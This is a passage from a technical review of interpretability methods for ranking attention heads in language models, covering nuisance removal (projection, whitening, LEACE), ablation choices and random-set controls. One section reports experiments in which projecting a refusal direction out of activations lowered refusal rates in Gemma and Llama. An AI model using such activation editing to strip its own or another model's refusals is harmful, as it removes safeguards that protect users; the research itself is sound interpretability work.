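T is one for positive prompts and zero for negative ones, so β_h estimates the class difference between prompts of equal length. This assumes that the effect of length is linear and the same in both classes. None of these designs removes a nuisance variable that the researchers did not anticipate.

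### Subtracting each head's mean

Scores that average over positive prompts alone, such as Su and colleagues' average cosine, also pick up vectors that a head writes on every prompt. Centring removes these constants:

ã_h(x) = a_h(x) − ā_h

where ā_h is the head's mean output over both classes. If half the prompts are positive, the average of ã_h(x) over the positive ones is exactly Δ_h/2, so projecting it onto d ranks the heads in the same order as projecting the class difference. Head D in the earlier example, which wrote 3v on every prompt, is left with no output at all.

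Centring does little harm, but it can't remove a nuisance that differs between the classes, and it doesn't change scores based on Δ_h, where constants already cancel. It also requires negative prompts. Subtracting the mean over the positive prompts alone would reduce every head's average to zero. Subtracting the mean over ordinary text would leave everything that distinguishes the positive prompts from ordinary text, including their format.

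### Projecting out a known nuisance

Suppose that a contrast that varies only prompt length has yielded a direction v of length one. Projecting v out of a vector x means subtracting the component of x along v:

Px = x − (v · x) v

If there are several nuisances, the researcher first finds perpendicular directions that span the same subspace, then subtracts the component along each.

Removing the shared component restores the correct order for heads A, B and C. The direction d = 1.8u + 2.3v becomes 1.8u, and the heads' projections onto it are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6.

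| Score after cleaning | Head A | Head B | Head C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto cleaned d | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A, C, B |
| Write norm of cleaned outputs | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A, C, B |
| Cosine of original outputs with cleaned d | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.89 | A, C, B |
| Cosine of cleaned outputs with cleaned d | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |

For the projection score, removing v from d is enough, because (Pd) · Δ_h equals d · (PΔ_h). The write norm doesn't use d, so v has to be removed from the head outputs. For the cosine, it is better to remove v only from d. If v is removed from both vectors in this two-dimensional example, every head points along u, and even head B looks like a perfect specialist.

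The repair also depends on an accurate estimate of v. If the estimate is off by more than 13 degrees in the direction away from u, head B still ranks above head C. If it is off by more than 19 degrees towards u, head B gets a large negative score, so a ranking by absolute value again puts it above head C. Balancing the behaviour across the length contrast keeps the estimate from shifting towards u.

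### Using the variation within each class

Projecting out v requires labels for the nuisance. Two other methods use only the spread of activations within each class, on the assumption that large differences among prompts with the same label have little to do with the behaviour.

One method removes the top principal components. Let Q be a matrix whose k columns are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most within the classes. The cleaned direction is

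d − QQᵀd

Suppose the within-class standard deviation in the three-head example is 3 along v and 1 along u. The top component is then v, and removing it ranks the heads A, C, B. But the activations may vary more along u, perhaps because some positive prompts show the behaviour much more strongly than others. The same procedure then removes u, leaves 2.3v, and ranks the heads B, C, A.

Whitening discounts high-variance directions instead of deleting a few of them. It rescales the activations so that they spread equally in every direction within the classes. The difference of means after this rescaling, translated into a probe on the original activations, is the linear discriminant:

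w = Σ_W⁻¹ d

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance. This is the family w_λ defined earlier, with λ set to zero. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other probe direction classifies more accurately.

With the standard deviations of 3 and 1, w is 1.80u + 0.26v, only 8 degrees from u. The scores w · Δ_h are 1.80 for head A, 0.87 for head B and 1.16 for head C, so the heads rank in the correct order, A, C, B. Whitening gives this order whenever the standard deviation along v exceeds 2.33.

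As with probe accuracy, the correction fails if the nuisance barely varies within a class. Whitening also needs a lot of data. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, Σ_W has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse with fewer than 4,098 prompts. Adding λI makes it invertible but moves w back towards d.

### Why a good classifier can point away from what the model writes

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain the main difficulty with whitened directions in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They study brain recordings, where researchers had been interpreting a classifier's weights as a map of which sensors pick up a mental process.

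One of their examples has two sensors. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only sensor 1 responds to the condition. The noise in the two sensors is correlated, so sensor 2 can help cancel the noise in sensor 1. The linear discriminant therefore has weights proportional to (1, 2), with the larger weight on the sensor that contains no information about the class. These weights are right for classification, since the classifier's output correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for sensor 1 alone.

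Haufe and colleagues distinguish a *filter*, the direction that best extracts a signal, from a *pattern*, the direction in which the signal appears in the data. A single filter w has the pattern

a = Σ_x w / Var(w · x)

where Σ_x is the covariance of all the data. In the example, the pattern points along (1, 0), as it should. They also tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors. The patterns correlated with the true signal at 0.96 to 0.99, while the logistic-regression filters reached only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty used in fitting.

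For a linear discriminant, the pattern is always proportional to the difference of means. So d is the direction in which the activations differ between the classes, while w may include directions that only help to cancel noise.

This affects how a ranking divides credit between heads. Suppose two heads have class differences of (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1), which add up to (3, 0). Projected onto d, each contributes half. Scored with the filter (1, 2), they get 3.5 and −0.5, so the first head appears to account for more than the whole difference and the second appears to reduce it. The filter scores correctly measure each head's effect on the probe's output, but not its contribution to the class difference in the stream. A weight-based score that used this filter would be even more misleading, because it would mainly favor heads that pass on the second coordinate, where the classes don't differ.

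Probe weights (filters) also differ from patterns in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes on whole-layer activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99, but between the pattern and the probe weights it was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights also varied more with the training data. When each probe was trained on five overlapping subsets of the questions, the two least similar sets of weights had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the differences of means.

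*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses an artificial example to show another problem with filters. When the signal is a thousand times larger, logistic regression needs a proportionally smaller weight to read it, so the filter's direction moves further from the signal's as the signal grows. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recommends using patterns to specify a concept, and reports that results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern.

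These results favour d over w for ranking heads by what they write, but only if the prompts are balanced. Haufe and colleagues point out that when two processes are correlated, the pattern for one will also show the other, and that data analysis can't determine whether the correlation is natural or a flaw in the experiment. Whitening d to reduce the nuisance and then converting the result into a pattern doesn't help, because Σ_W(Σ_W⁻¹d) is just d, which still contains the nuisance.

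### Erasing a nuisance from the activations

Concept erasure aims to change the activations so that no linear probe can detect the nuisance. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the nuisance.
2. Project its weight vector out of all the activations.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

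One round isn't enough because the classifier's weights are a filter and need not point along the difference between the classes. In the two-sensor example, projecting (1, 2) out of the class difference (3, 0) leaves (2.4, −1.2), which is still 89 per cent as long. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85 per cent of the time. Later MLPs in a transformer are also nonlinear, so they could still use a nuisance that linear probes can't detect.

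Each round deletes one dimension, or more if the nuisance has several classes. *LEACE* (2023) reports that 20 rounds aimed at part-of-speech information in the language model BERT removed 360 of 768 dimensions and still left some of the information linearly readable. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every round also shortens the vectors. Some heads will lose more length than others for reasons unrelated to the nuisance, which could change their ranking by write norm.

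Projecting out only the nuisance's own difference of means, n, removes much less. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along n hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection did, and it changed the relations between other words less. However, the 35 rounds did better on one test of biased word associations.

*LEACE* proves that linear predictors can't do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all the classes have the same mean. One projection that removes n is therefore enough. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, so a linear score may still rank the classes better than chance after erasure.

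Many linear operations remove n, and the LEACE method uses the one that changes the activations least on average. It whitens them, projects out the nuisance and reverses the whitening. For a nuisance with two values and an invertible covariance Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − n · [nᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [nᵀΣ⁻¹n]

where μ is the mean activation. The method thus measures the nuisance with the filter Σ⁻¹n and subtracts it along the pattern n. Ordinary projection uses n for both. As *MidSteer* (2026) proves, the two methods coincide if the activations have a mean of zero and spread equally in all directions, which real activations don't.

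The removal method can greatly change how important the removed component appears. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured the model's text-prediction error in bits per byte. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't account for correlations between features. Erasing random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect. Much of the damage from the older method therefore came from disrupting information other than part of speech.

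Even careful erasure can reduce accuracy on other tasks. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of biographies, a classifier predicted people's professions with 77.3 per cent accuracy instead of 79.3. The typical gap between how often it correctly recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Training a new classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158, so some information that separated the groups within professions must have survived.

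A nuisance can also disappear from the dataset as a whole but remain within each class. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of gender among nurses, and address it by training each classifier on people from a single profession. The equivalent for a head ranking is to estimate n separately on positive and negative prompts and average the two estimates, which also keeps the behaviour out of n.

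*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also discusses SPLINCE, a method that erases a nuisance but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. For two classes, that covariance is proportional to d, so SPLINCE leaves d unchanged, including the contamination. It could change a ranking only through its effect on the individual head outputs.

### When the behaviour and the nuisance overlap

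So far, the nuisance direction v has been perpendicular to the behaviour direction. Now suppose that the model represents the behaviour along

b = 0.8u + 0.6v

One head writes 0.9u and another writes 1.0b. Their components along b are 0.72 and 1.0, so the second head contributes more. Projecting out v leaves the first head with 0.9u and the second with 0.8u, which reverses their order.

A more sophisticated linear method, such as LEACE, doesn't help, because any linear operation that maps v to zero must turn the two outputs into 0.9 and 0.8 times the same vector. The order is therefore the same as with ordinary projection.

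Which order is right depends on how later components read the stream, which can't be determined from the activations alone. If they respond to the component along b, the second head matters more, and cleaning has made the ranking worse. If they respond only to the component along u and not to v, the first head matters more, and cleaning has improved the ranking.

Projecting out the nuisance direction removes more of the behaviour direction when the two overlap more. If their cosine is c, √(1 − c²) of the behaviour direction's length remains. This is 80 per cent in this example, but only 56 per cent at a cosine of 0.83, the highest that Klein found between the directions for service and food sentiment. Reporting the ranking both before and after projection is therefore sensible. A head that ranks high only after projection may have risen because its competitors lost part of their behaviour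 component.

### Do cleaned directions work better?

In 2026, an independent researcher posted unreviewed experiments that compared plain and cleaned directions for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. The experiments tested whether each direction could detect the behaviour, whether subtracting it could steer the model, and whether projecting it out at every token made the behaviour less frequent. The last test checks necessity, because the behaviour should weaken if the model relies on the removed component.

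Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and all of them could steer it. Results on the necessity check varied much more. In the table, the cleaned direction is d without its component along the top within-class principal component.

| Model and behaviour | Projecting out plain d | Projecting out logistic direction | Cosine of plain and cleaned d |
|---|---|---|---|
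| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it | At least 0.92 |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Did not reduce it | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints | 0.12 |

If the cosine between d before and after cleaning is c, the cleaning removed 1 − c² of d's squared length, which lay along the top component. This fraction was 99 per cent in Mistral, 71 per cent in Gemma and at most 15 per cent for refusal in Llama.

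The best evidence for cleaning comes from Gemma, where projecting out the cleaned direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points, whereas projecting out the plain one raised it by 3. The three-head example suggests how projecting out a contaminated direction could fail to reduce a behaviour. In that example, d is 52 degrees from u, so projecting out d leaves 62 per cent of the behaviour's component along u. The Mistral result is less informative because its plain direction had an AUROC of 0.49 and so couldn't detect refusal.

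Cleaning somewhat weakened the effect for refusal in Llama-3, presumably because the top component contained part of the behaviour. The researcher therefore suggests using the uncleaned direction d if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the cleaned direction otherwise, then running the necessity check on the chosen direction. Under this rule, the chosen direction passed the check in 17 of 22 cases and failed in the other 5.

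But the researcher chose the threshold after seeing these 22 cases, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have led to the same choices in them. The threshold may not work for other behaviours. A failed necessity check is also ambiguous, since later components may restore what the projection removed. Finally, the experiments used whole-layer directions and never ranked heads, so they only indirectly support cleaning d before scoring heads.

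### Treating the shared subspace as the signal

Some researchers keep only the shared subspace instead of removing it. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted to make reasoning models spend less time checking and backtracking. They labelled a reasoning step "non-linear" if it contained keywords such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", trained a probe on each head to recognise such steps, and ranked the heads by probe accuracy. They used each selected head's average activation on non-linear steps as its steering vector v_h.

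They then filtered these vectors. They added up the activations of all the heads in a layer, found the n directions along which the total varied most, and kept only the part of each steering vector that lay in those directions:

v̂_h = Q_n Q_nᵀ v_h

Here the columns of Q_n are the n directions. Zhang and colleagues treat everything outside this subspace as noise from the calibration data and the keyword labels. They use one subspace for the whole layer because a separate one for each head would make the heads' vectors hard to compare. The sum makes sense only for full-width outputs, since the coordinates of the short vectors before W_O have no common meaning across heads.

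This filter acts on the steering vectors after the heads have been ranked. Applying the same idea to the ranking itself could amplify the contamination. In the three-head example with more variation along v, keeping only the top direction would leave the heads with 0, 2.0 and 0.3, and head B would come first by a wide margin. The keyword labels make a similar error plausible here, because a head that responds to the word "Wait" looks the same as one that responds to a change of approach.

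The complete method worked well in some tests. On one set of competition problems, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.5 to 90 per cent and cut the number of tokens generated by 37.6 per cent. But the main comparisons test the whole method against other methods, so they don't show whether the filter helped or whether the shared subspace carries reasoning, wording or both. These questions may not matter much for steering if the model becomes faster and stays accurate, but they matter a great deal for claims about what individual heads do.

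### Heads chosen with an orthogonal probe

Only one experiment discussed here ranked heads with both an original direction and a direction perpendicular to it. In the self-published study *Clean Fine-Tuning Rotates the Authority-Flip Response Along the Confidence Axis*, Ohprecio (2026) examined how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changes its answer to a medical multiple-choice question when an invented clinical guideline precedes the question.

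The original direction was the mean activation on the quarter of questions where the model was most confident, minus the mean on the quarter where it was least confident. Ohprecio ranked heads with the weight-based score ‖W_O^h W_V^h d̂‖ and took the top three in each of layers 25 and 31. For the second set of heads, he projected the original direction out of the activations on 1,024 non-medical questions, fitted a new probe to predict which answers the guideline would change, and used the same score to choose six heads from the same layers. He then set one group of heads to zero, fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary questions, and tested it on 500 medical questions.

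| Heads set to zero | Answers changed by the guideline (%) | Accuracy without the guideline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 47.2 |
| Six from the original direction | 15.4 | 43.8 |
| Six from the orthogonal probe | 34.6 | 40.8 |

Removing the heads selected using the original direction halved the number of changed answers. Removing those selected using the orthogonal probe seemed to increase the number slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

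Ohprecio's result does not show that projecting out a direction harms head rankings. He removed the direction he thought was responsible for the behaviour, not a nuisance direction, so we would expect the remaining directions to yield less useful heads. The two rankings also differed in their labels (confidence against changed answers), questions (medical against non-medical) and type of probe. Any of these differences could have caused the gap.

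The original direction also had an unfair advantage because Ohprecio computed it from the same 500 questions he used to test the heads, whereas the orthogonal probe was fitted without them. He acknowledges this and leaves a test on separate medical questions to future work. Chance variation in fine-tuning adds uncertainty. In two runs of the orthogonal condition, 14.3 per cent and 23.5 per cent of answers changed among the 119 highest-confidence questions.

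The scores barely separated the heads. If all 32 heads in a layer had equal scores, any three would account for 9.4 per cent of the layer's total. The top three for the original direction accounted for 10.8 per cent in layer 25 and 13.0 per cent in layer 31, and the top three for the orthogonal probe accounted for slightly more (11.5 and 13.4 per cent). Two heads were in both sets, although the directions were perpendicular and chance would produce only about 0.6 shared heads. Large weights may explain the overlap, because they raise this score whatever the direction.

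A fair test of removing the shared component would use the same labels, prompts and type of probe to rank the heads before and after removal, and would project out a nuisance component identified beforehand. It would evaluate the heads on new questions, repeat the fine-tuning several times, and compare the results with those for random heads from the same layers.

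## Do interventions on the top-ranked heads confirm the ranking?

Even a ranking from balanced prompts only describes what the heads write. To find out whether the model uses that output, researchers ablate or patch the top-ranked heads and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the heads affect the behaviour, but possibly for reasons unrelated to their scores.

### What a behavioural effect can confirm

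Let M measure the behaviour, for example as the log-probability of the answer "true". Let g be the gradient of M, the vector that gives how fast M rises as the residual stream moves in each direction. If an ablation removes a small vector r from the stream, M falls by about g · r. Suppose the researcher replaces a head's output on each positive prompt with its output on the matching negative prompt. On average this removes the head's class difference, so

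drop in M ≈ g · Δ_h

The projection score, d̂ · Δ_h, measures Δ_h along the probe direction d̂. The intervention instead measures Δ_h approximately along g, the direction to which later layers respond. This approximation gets worse for large changes, and g varies between layers and prompts.

In the earlier example with heads A, B and C, projecting onto the contaminated direction d ranked head B first, although B writes mostly along the nuisance direction v and only a little along the behaviour direction u.

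| Quantity | Head A | Head B | Head C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto d | 0.62 | 1.70 | 0.61 | B, A, C |
| Drop in M if g = u | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | A, C, B |
| Drop in M if g = 0.5u + 0.5v | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.45 | B, A, C |
| The same g, prompts matched on the nuisance | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | A, C, B |

If the model responds only to u, replacing head B's output still lowers M by 0.2. That is probably a larger drop than replacing a typical head's output would cause in a large model, so a researcher who compared only the top head with random heads would think the ranking was right. Testing heads A and C as well would show that it is wrong.

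If the model's answer also depends on the nuisance, the intervention can reproduce the contaminated order exactly. Suppose v is statement length, and the model more readily calls long statements true. Head B then has the largest effect, 1.1, but 1.0 of that comes from length. Using pairs of equal length reduces its effect to 0.1 and restores the correct order. The intervention prompts therefore need the same balancing as the ranking prompts.

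### Removing one head and nothing else

An ablation can easily remove the wrong thing, as in the projection-level error that Huang found in existing code. In GPT-2 small, each layer's attention output has 768 coordinates. Setting 64 of them to zero after the output matrix, in an attempt to remove one of the 12 heads, deletes those coordinates from the outputs of all 12 and leaves the other 704 coordinates of the intended head's output in place.

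This is why, as described earlier, the wrong and the correct ablation gave almost unrelated results. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, Huang found a correlation of only 0.001 between their effects. The two versions differed by 0.067 nats per head on average in GPT-2 small, more than twice the average effect of correctly ablating a random head. (A nat is a unit of natural-log probability, and losing one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.)

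A quick way to check an ablation is to confirm that z_h, the head's short vector before W_O, is zero and that the other heads' vectors in that layer are unchanged. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a transformer for tabular data, also patches heads before W_O.

### Zero, the mean or another prompt's output

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Let ā_h be the head's mean output over equal numbers of positive and negative prompts. On an average positive prompt the head writes ā_h + Δ_h/2, and the three usual replacements remove different parts of it:

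- zero ablation removes ā_h + Δ_h/2
- mean ablation removes Δ_h/2
- the output from a matched negative prompt removes Δ_h

Zero ablation therefore also removes the head's constant output, which doesn't affect the class difference. Head D in the earlier example wrote 3v on every prompt and had a class difference of zero. With g = 0.5u + 0.5v, zero ablation of head D lowers M by 1.5, more than the largest effect in the table above, while mean ablation leaves M unchanged.

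In an unreviewed experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an independent researcher found that the two methods identified different heads. To find the head responsible for a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to repeated words, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and measured the feature's activation.

| Head | Change under zero ablation (%) | Change under mean ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|
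| 3 | −57 | +7 |
| 6 | −12 | +1 |
| 0 | −19 | +4 |
| 2 | About 0 | +14 |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature. Under mean ablation, however, removing head 3 slightly raises the activation, and removing head 2 has the largest effect, also an increase. The methods probably differ because these heads never output exactly zero in training, so later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Both methods reduced a different feature by about 30 per cent when applied to head 6. The experiment covers one layer of one model and uses artificial prompts, so it doesn't establish how common such reversals are.

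Mean ablation and replacement with the output from a matched prompt are the better tests of a ranking based on class differences, because they leave constant outputs unchanged. However, the mean can be a vector that the head never produces on a real prompt. Using the output from a matched prompt avoids this problem, but it also changes anything else in the head's output that differs between the two prompts.

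### Matched controls on new prompts

A sound test of a ranking needs several precautions:

1. Split the prompts before computing any scores. Choose the heads on one part and measure the effects on the other.
2. Measure the behaviour on a scale that can move in both directions.
3. Compare the chosen heads with many random sets of the same number from the same layers, matched on the typical length of the vector that the ablation removes.
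4. Ablate low-ranked and middle-ranked heads too, and check whether the effect falls with the score.
5. Measure abilities that should not depend on the heads.

Without the split, the comparison favours the chosen heads, since a head that ranks first often owes part of its score to chance.

Accuracy is often a poor measure of an ablation's effect. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 small gave no correct answers to additions such as "3 + 5", so removing heads couldn't lower its accuracy. Another task repeated a list of four words, and the model had to supply the fourth word the second time. It was right 99.5 per cent of the time, and an ablation could reduce its confidence a good deal without changing an answer. The log-probability of the correct answer could still fall in both tasks.

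Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 word lists and tested them on 100 other lists. Each control set also had five heads.

| Heads | Mean effect on new word lists (nats) | Range of middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads, 1,000 sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers, 1,000 sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

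No control set had as large an effect as the chosen heads, and the order of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). The effect is therefore not due to chance or depth. However, Huang didn't match the controls on output size. Each number is also an average over heads removed one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all five are removed together.

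Huang's intervention also doesn't show that the five heads do the copying. Huang subtracted the effect on the additions from the effect on the word lists. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads, which is within the range for random sets of heads (p = 0.078). In a planned repetition with 500 examples, it fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the difference was larger for the chosen heads than for random sets (p = 0.001), so the result may depend on the model.

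Other work on GPT-2 small adds to the doubt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) lists three heads with strong induction behaviour, which the word lists require, and none is among Huang's five. Four of Huang's five are in the first two layers. Of these four, one attends to earlier copies of a token, one tends to attend to the preceding token, and one writes information about position. Removing such heads could hurt copying if later heads rely on their output. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads carry out induction.

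Checking whether the score tracks the effect requires ablating low-ranked heads as well as top-ranked ones. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports two heads in the table model's first layer whose attention was equally concentrated, but only one had a large effect when ablated. Ranking by concentration would have placed them equally. If a researcher had ablated only the head with the large effect, concentration would have looked like a good score.

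### How wide a random baseline can be

A single random set of heads is a poor control because random sets can differ greatly. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images. Its scores measure a head's attention to the relevant part of an image, not how far the head writes along a probe direction, but the problem with controls is the same.

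They varied the phrasing of the question, the images, and the text tokens from which they measured attention. This gave 12 rankings of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and they kept the top 100 heads from each. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of these heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when they changed the images, 55 when they changed the phrasing, and 49 when they changed the tokens. A score can therefore be repeatable and still depend on an arbitrary choice, as with the bias heads that Alam audited.

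Kadir and Sonntag then applied two interventions to each set. In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend to one cell of a grid of four pictures, and compared the probability of the correct answer when the cell was the right one and when it was a wrong one. None of the 12 sets steered significantly better than random sets from the same layers (p was at least 0.14). Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier studies of visual heads had each compared their heads with a single random set. Even if the chosen heads are no better than random ones, they will score higher in such a comparison about half the time.

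The second intervention blocked the heads from attending to the image. The score was the fall in the probability of the correct answer, minus the fall for an unrelated image. Two of the 12 sets stood out, scoring 0.116 and 0.126. Each beat 250 random sets, which averaged close to zero. The 100 heads that attend most to images overall scored −0.002, and sets designed to cause general damage scored at most 0.025, so neither overall attention to images nor general damage explains the effect. However, the set that scored 0.126 steered no better than its random counterparts (0.148 against an average of 0.147).

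The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. A chosen set that beats all 20 random sets has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. With 12 chosen sets to test, a standard correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so 20 random sets could never give a significant result. With 250 random sets, the lowest possible corrected value is 12/251, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

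The steering result may be due to the strength of the intervention, which was the default in the earlier work and forces almost all of a head's attention onto the chosen cell. A pilot with weaker steering suggested that some of the chosen sets differ from random ones. Even so, successful steering is weak evidence for a ranking unless the researcher also steers random heads.

### Different heads can pass the same test

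Even if the chosen heads beat every control, a quite different set of heads might work equally well. Adler and colleagues compared two ways of choosing heads whose outputs specify which task a model should perform. One, from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), takes a head's average output on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow", and inserts it into prompts whose examples have scrambled answers. It then scores the head by how far this restores the correct answer.

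The other method needs no intervention. Adler and colleagues take each head's average output at the final colon of the task prompts, subtract its expected output at a colon in ordinary text, and rank heads by the length of the difference. This length is a write norm with ordinary text as the negative class.

In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings' top ten heads had only two or three in common. To test each top ten, the researchers added its heads' vectors together, inserted the sum into a prompt without examples, and counted correct answers. For the vectors, they tried both the heads' average outputs and the differences between those averages and the heads' outputs on ordinary text.

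| Task | Causal choice, plain outputs (%) | Causal choice, differences (%) | Write-norm choice, plain outputs (%) | Write-norm choice, differences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Capitals | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tense | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Languages | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Currencies | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |

When each set of heads uses its own method's vectors, the causal heads average 38 per cent over the six tasks and the write-norm heads 39 per cent, but the results differ widely on some tasks. The write-norm heads failed on capitals, and the causal heads nearly failed on translation. The comparison also depends on the vectors. When both sets use difference vectors, the causal heads average 58 per cent and the write-norm heads 39 per cent.

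On antonyms and languages, though, two largely different sets of heads did about equally well, so passing the test doesn't show that a set is the only one that works for a task. The sets may contribute at different stages, since the write-norm heads are mostly in layers 6 to 9 and the causal heads are mostly in layers 12 to 15. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the two sets of ten had four to seven heads in common and tied on all three tasks tested, while random sets of ten almost always failed.

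Subtracting the heads' average output on ordinary text was important in Gemma. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by the length of their average output without this subtraction, performance on the capitals task was zero at every intervention strength they tried. They attribute this to heads whose outputs are large for reasons unrelated to the task.

A head can also represent a concept consistently without having a large causal effect on the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares heads with a large causal effect to heads whose representation of a concept stays the same across prompt formats. The two kinds of head sit at similar depths, but the top 20 heads in each ranking barely overlap.

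### Backup heads

An ablation can also miss a head's real contribution, because other components may compensate for the missing head. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another often partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it such redundancy.

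The best-studied case is GPT-2 small choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Three name-mover heads normally copy the correct name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two effects of ablating them. Backup heads attend more to the name and copy it themselves. Negative heads, which normally lower the name's score, attend less to it and so lower the score less. Part of the score therefore recovers without other heads taking over the copying.

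The compensation is roughly the head's direct contribution to the answer's score minus the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 2 and the score drops by only 0.5, other components have supplied 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, using the tokens where the head contributes most. Many heads in the later layers showed this repair, but it was rarely complete. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence against a head's high ranking, especially in a late layer.

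Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because they do little while the main heads are working. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking heads by ordinary ablation placed a known backup head above another head only 60 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after removing the three name movers raised this to 94 per cent. The method requires knowing the main heads first, and the test included only eight known backups.

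Ablating the top-ranked heads together reduces the problem because they can no longer compensate for one another. But a group may contain both heads that support the answer and heads that oppose it, and removing both can leave the answer unchanged. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) addresses this by first labeling heads as supporting or suppressing the correct answer, then ablating them separately and together on new prompts without changing the labels.

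### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Ablation shows at most that a head is needed, and a head may be needed for many things. Quirke therefore distinguishes four kinds of evidence that a head carries a particular computation:

- Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
- Decodability: a probe can read the relevant information from the head.
- Repair: after an ablation, restoring the head's own activation in the same prompt undoes the damage.
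- Transfer: moving the activation into a different prompt makes the model carry out the original prompt's computation there.

Quirke tested heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, dates, clock times and properties of digits. He chose heads by setting each one's output to zero and measuring how much more this damaged performance on the target prompt type than on whichever other type it damaged most. The top five heads were clearly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, counting a set of factual questions as one of the prompt types.

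Clock-time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was one of the best cases. Removing its five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other type of prompt was 0.486 nats, a factor of 1.6. This shows that the damage is selective, but not how unusual these five heads are, because the comparison doesn't include removing other heads.

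Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt tokens repaired most of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6 per cent. The head therefore has most of its effect at the prompt tokens, where one would expect the model to select addition or subtraction. But in the transfer test, the activation from an addition prompt favoured the addition answer no more than the control patch did. The patch also made answers in an impossible format more likely, which suggests that it disturbed the prompt's general context.

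Other heads that passed the first three tests failed the fourth more plainly, with almost no effect or a negative one.

| Model | Task | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt (%) | Effect of transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B | Comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 95 | −0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | Comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 104 | −0.02 |
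| Mistral-7B | Dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102 | +0.001 |

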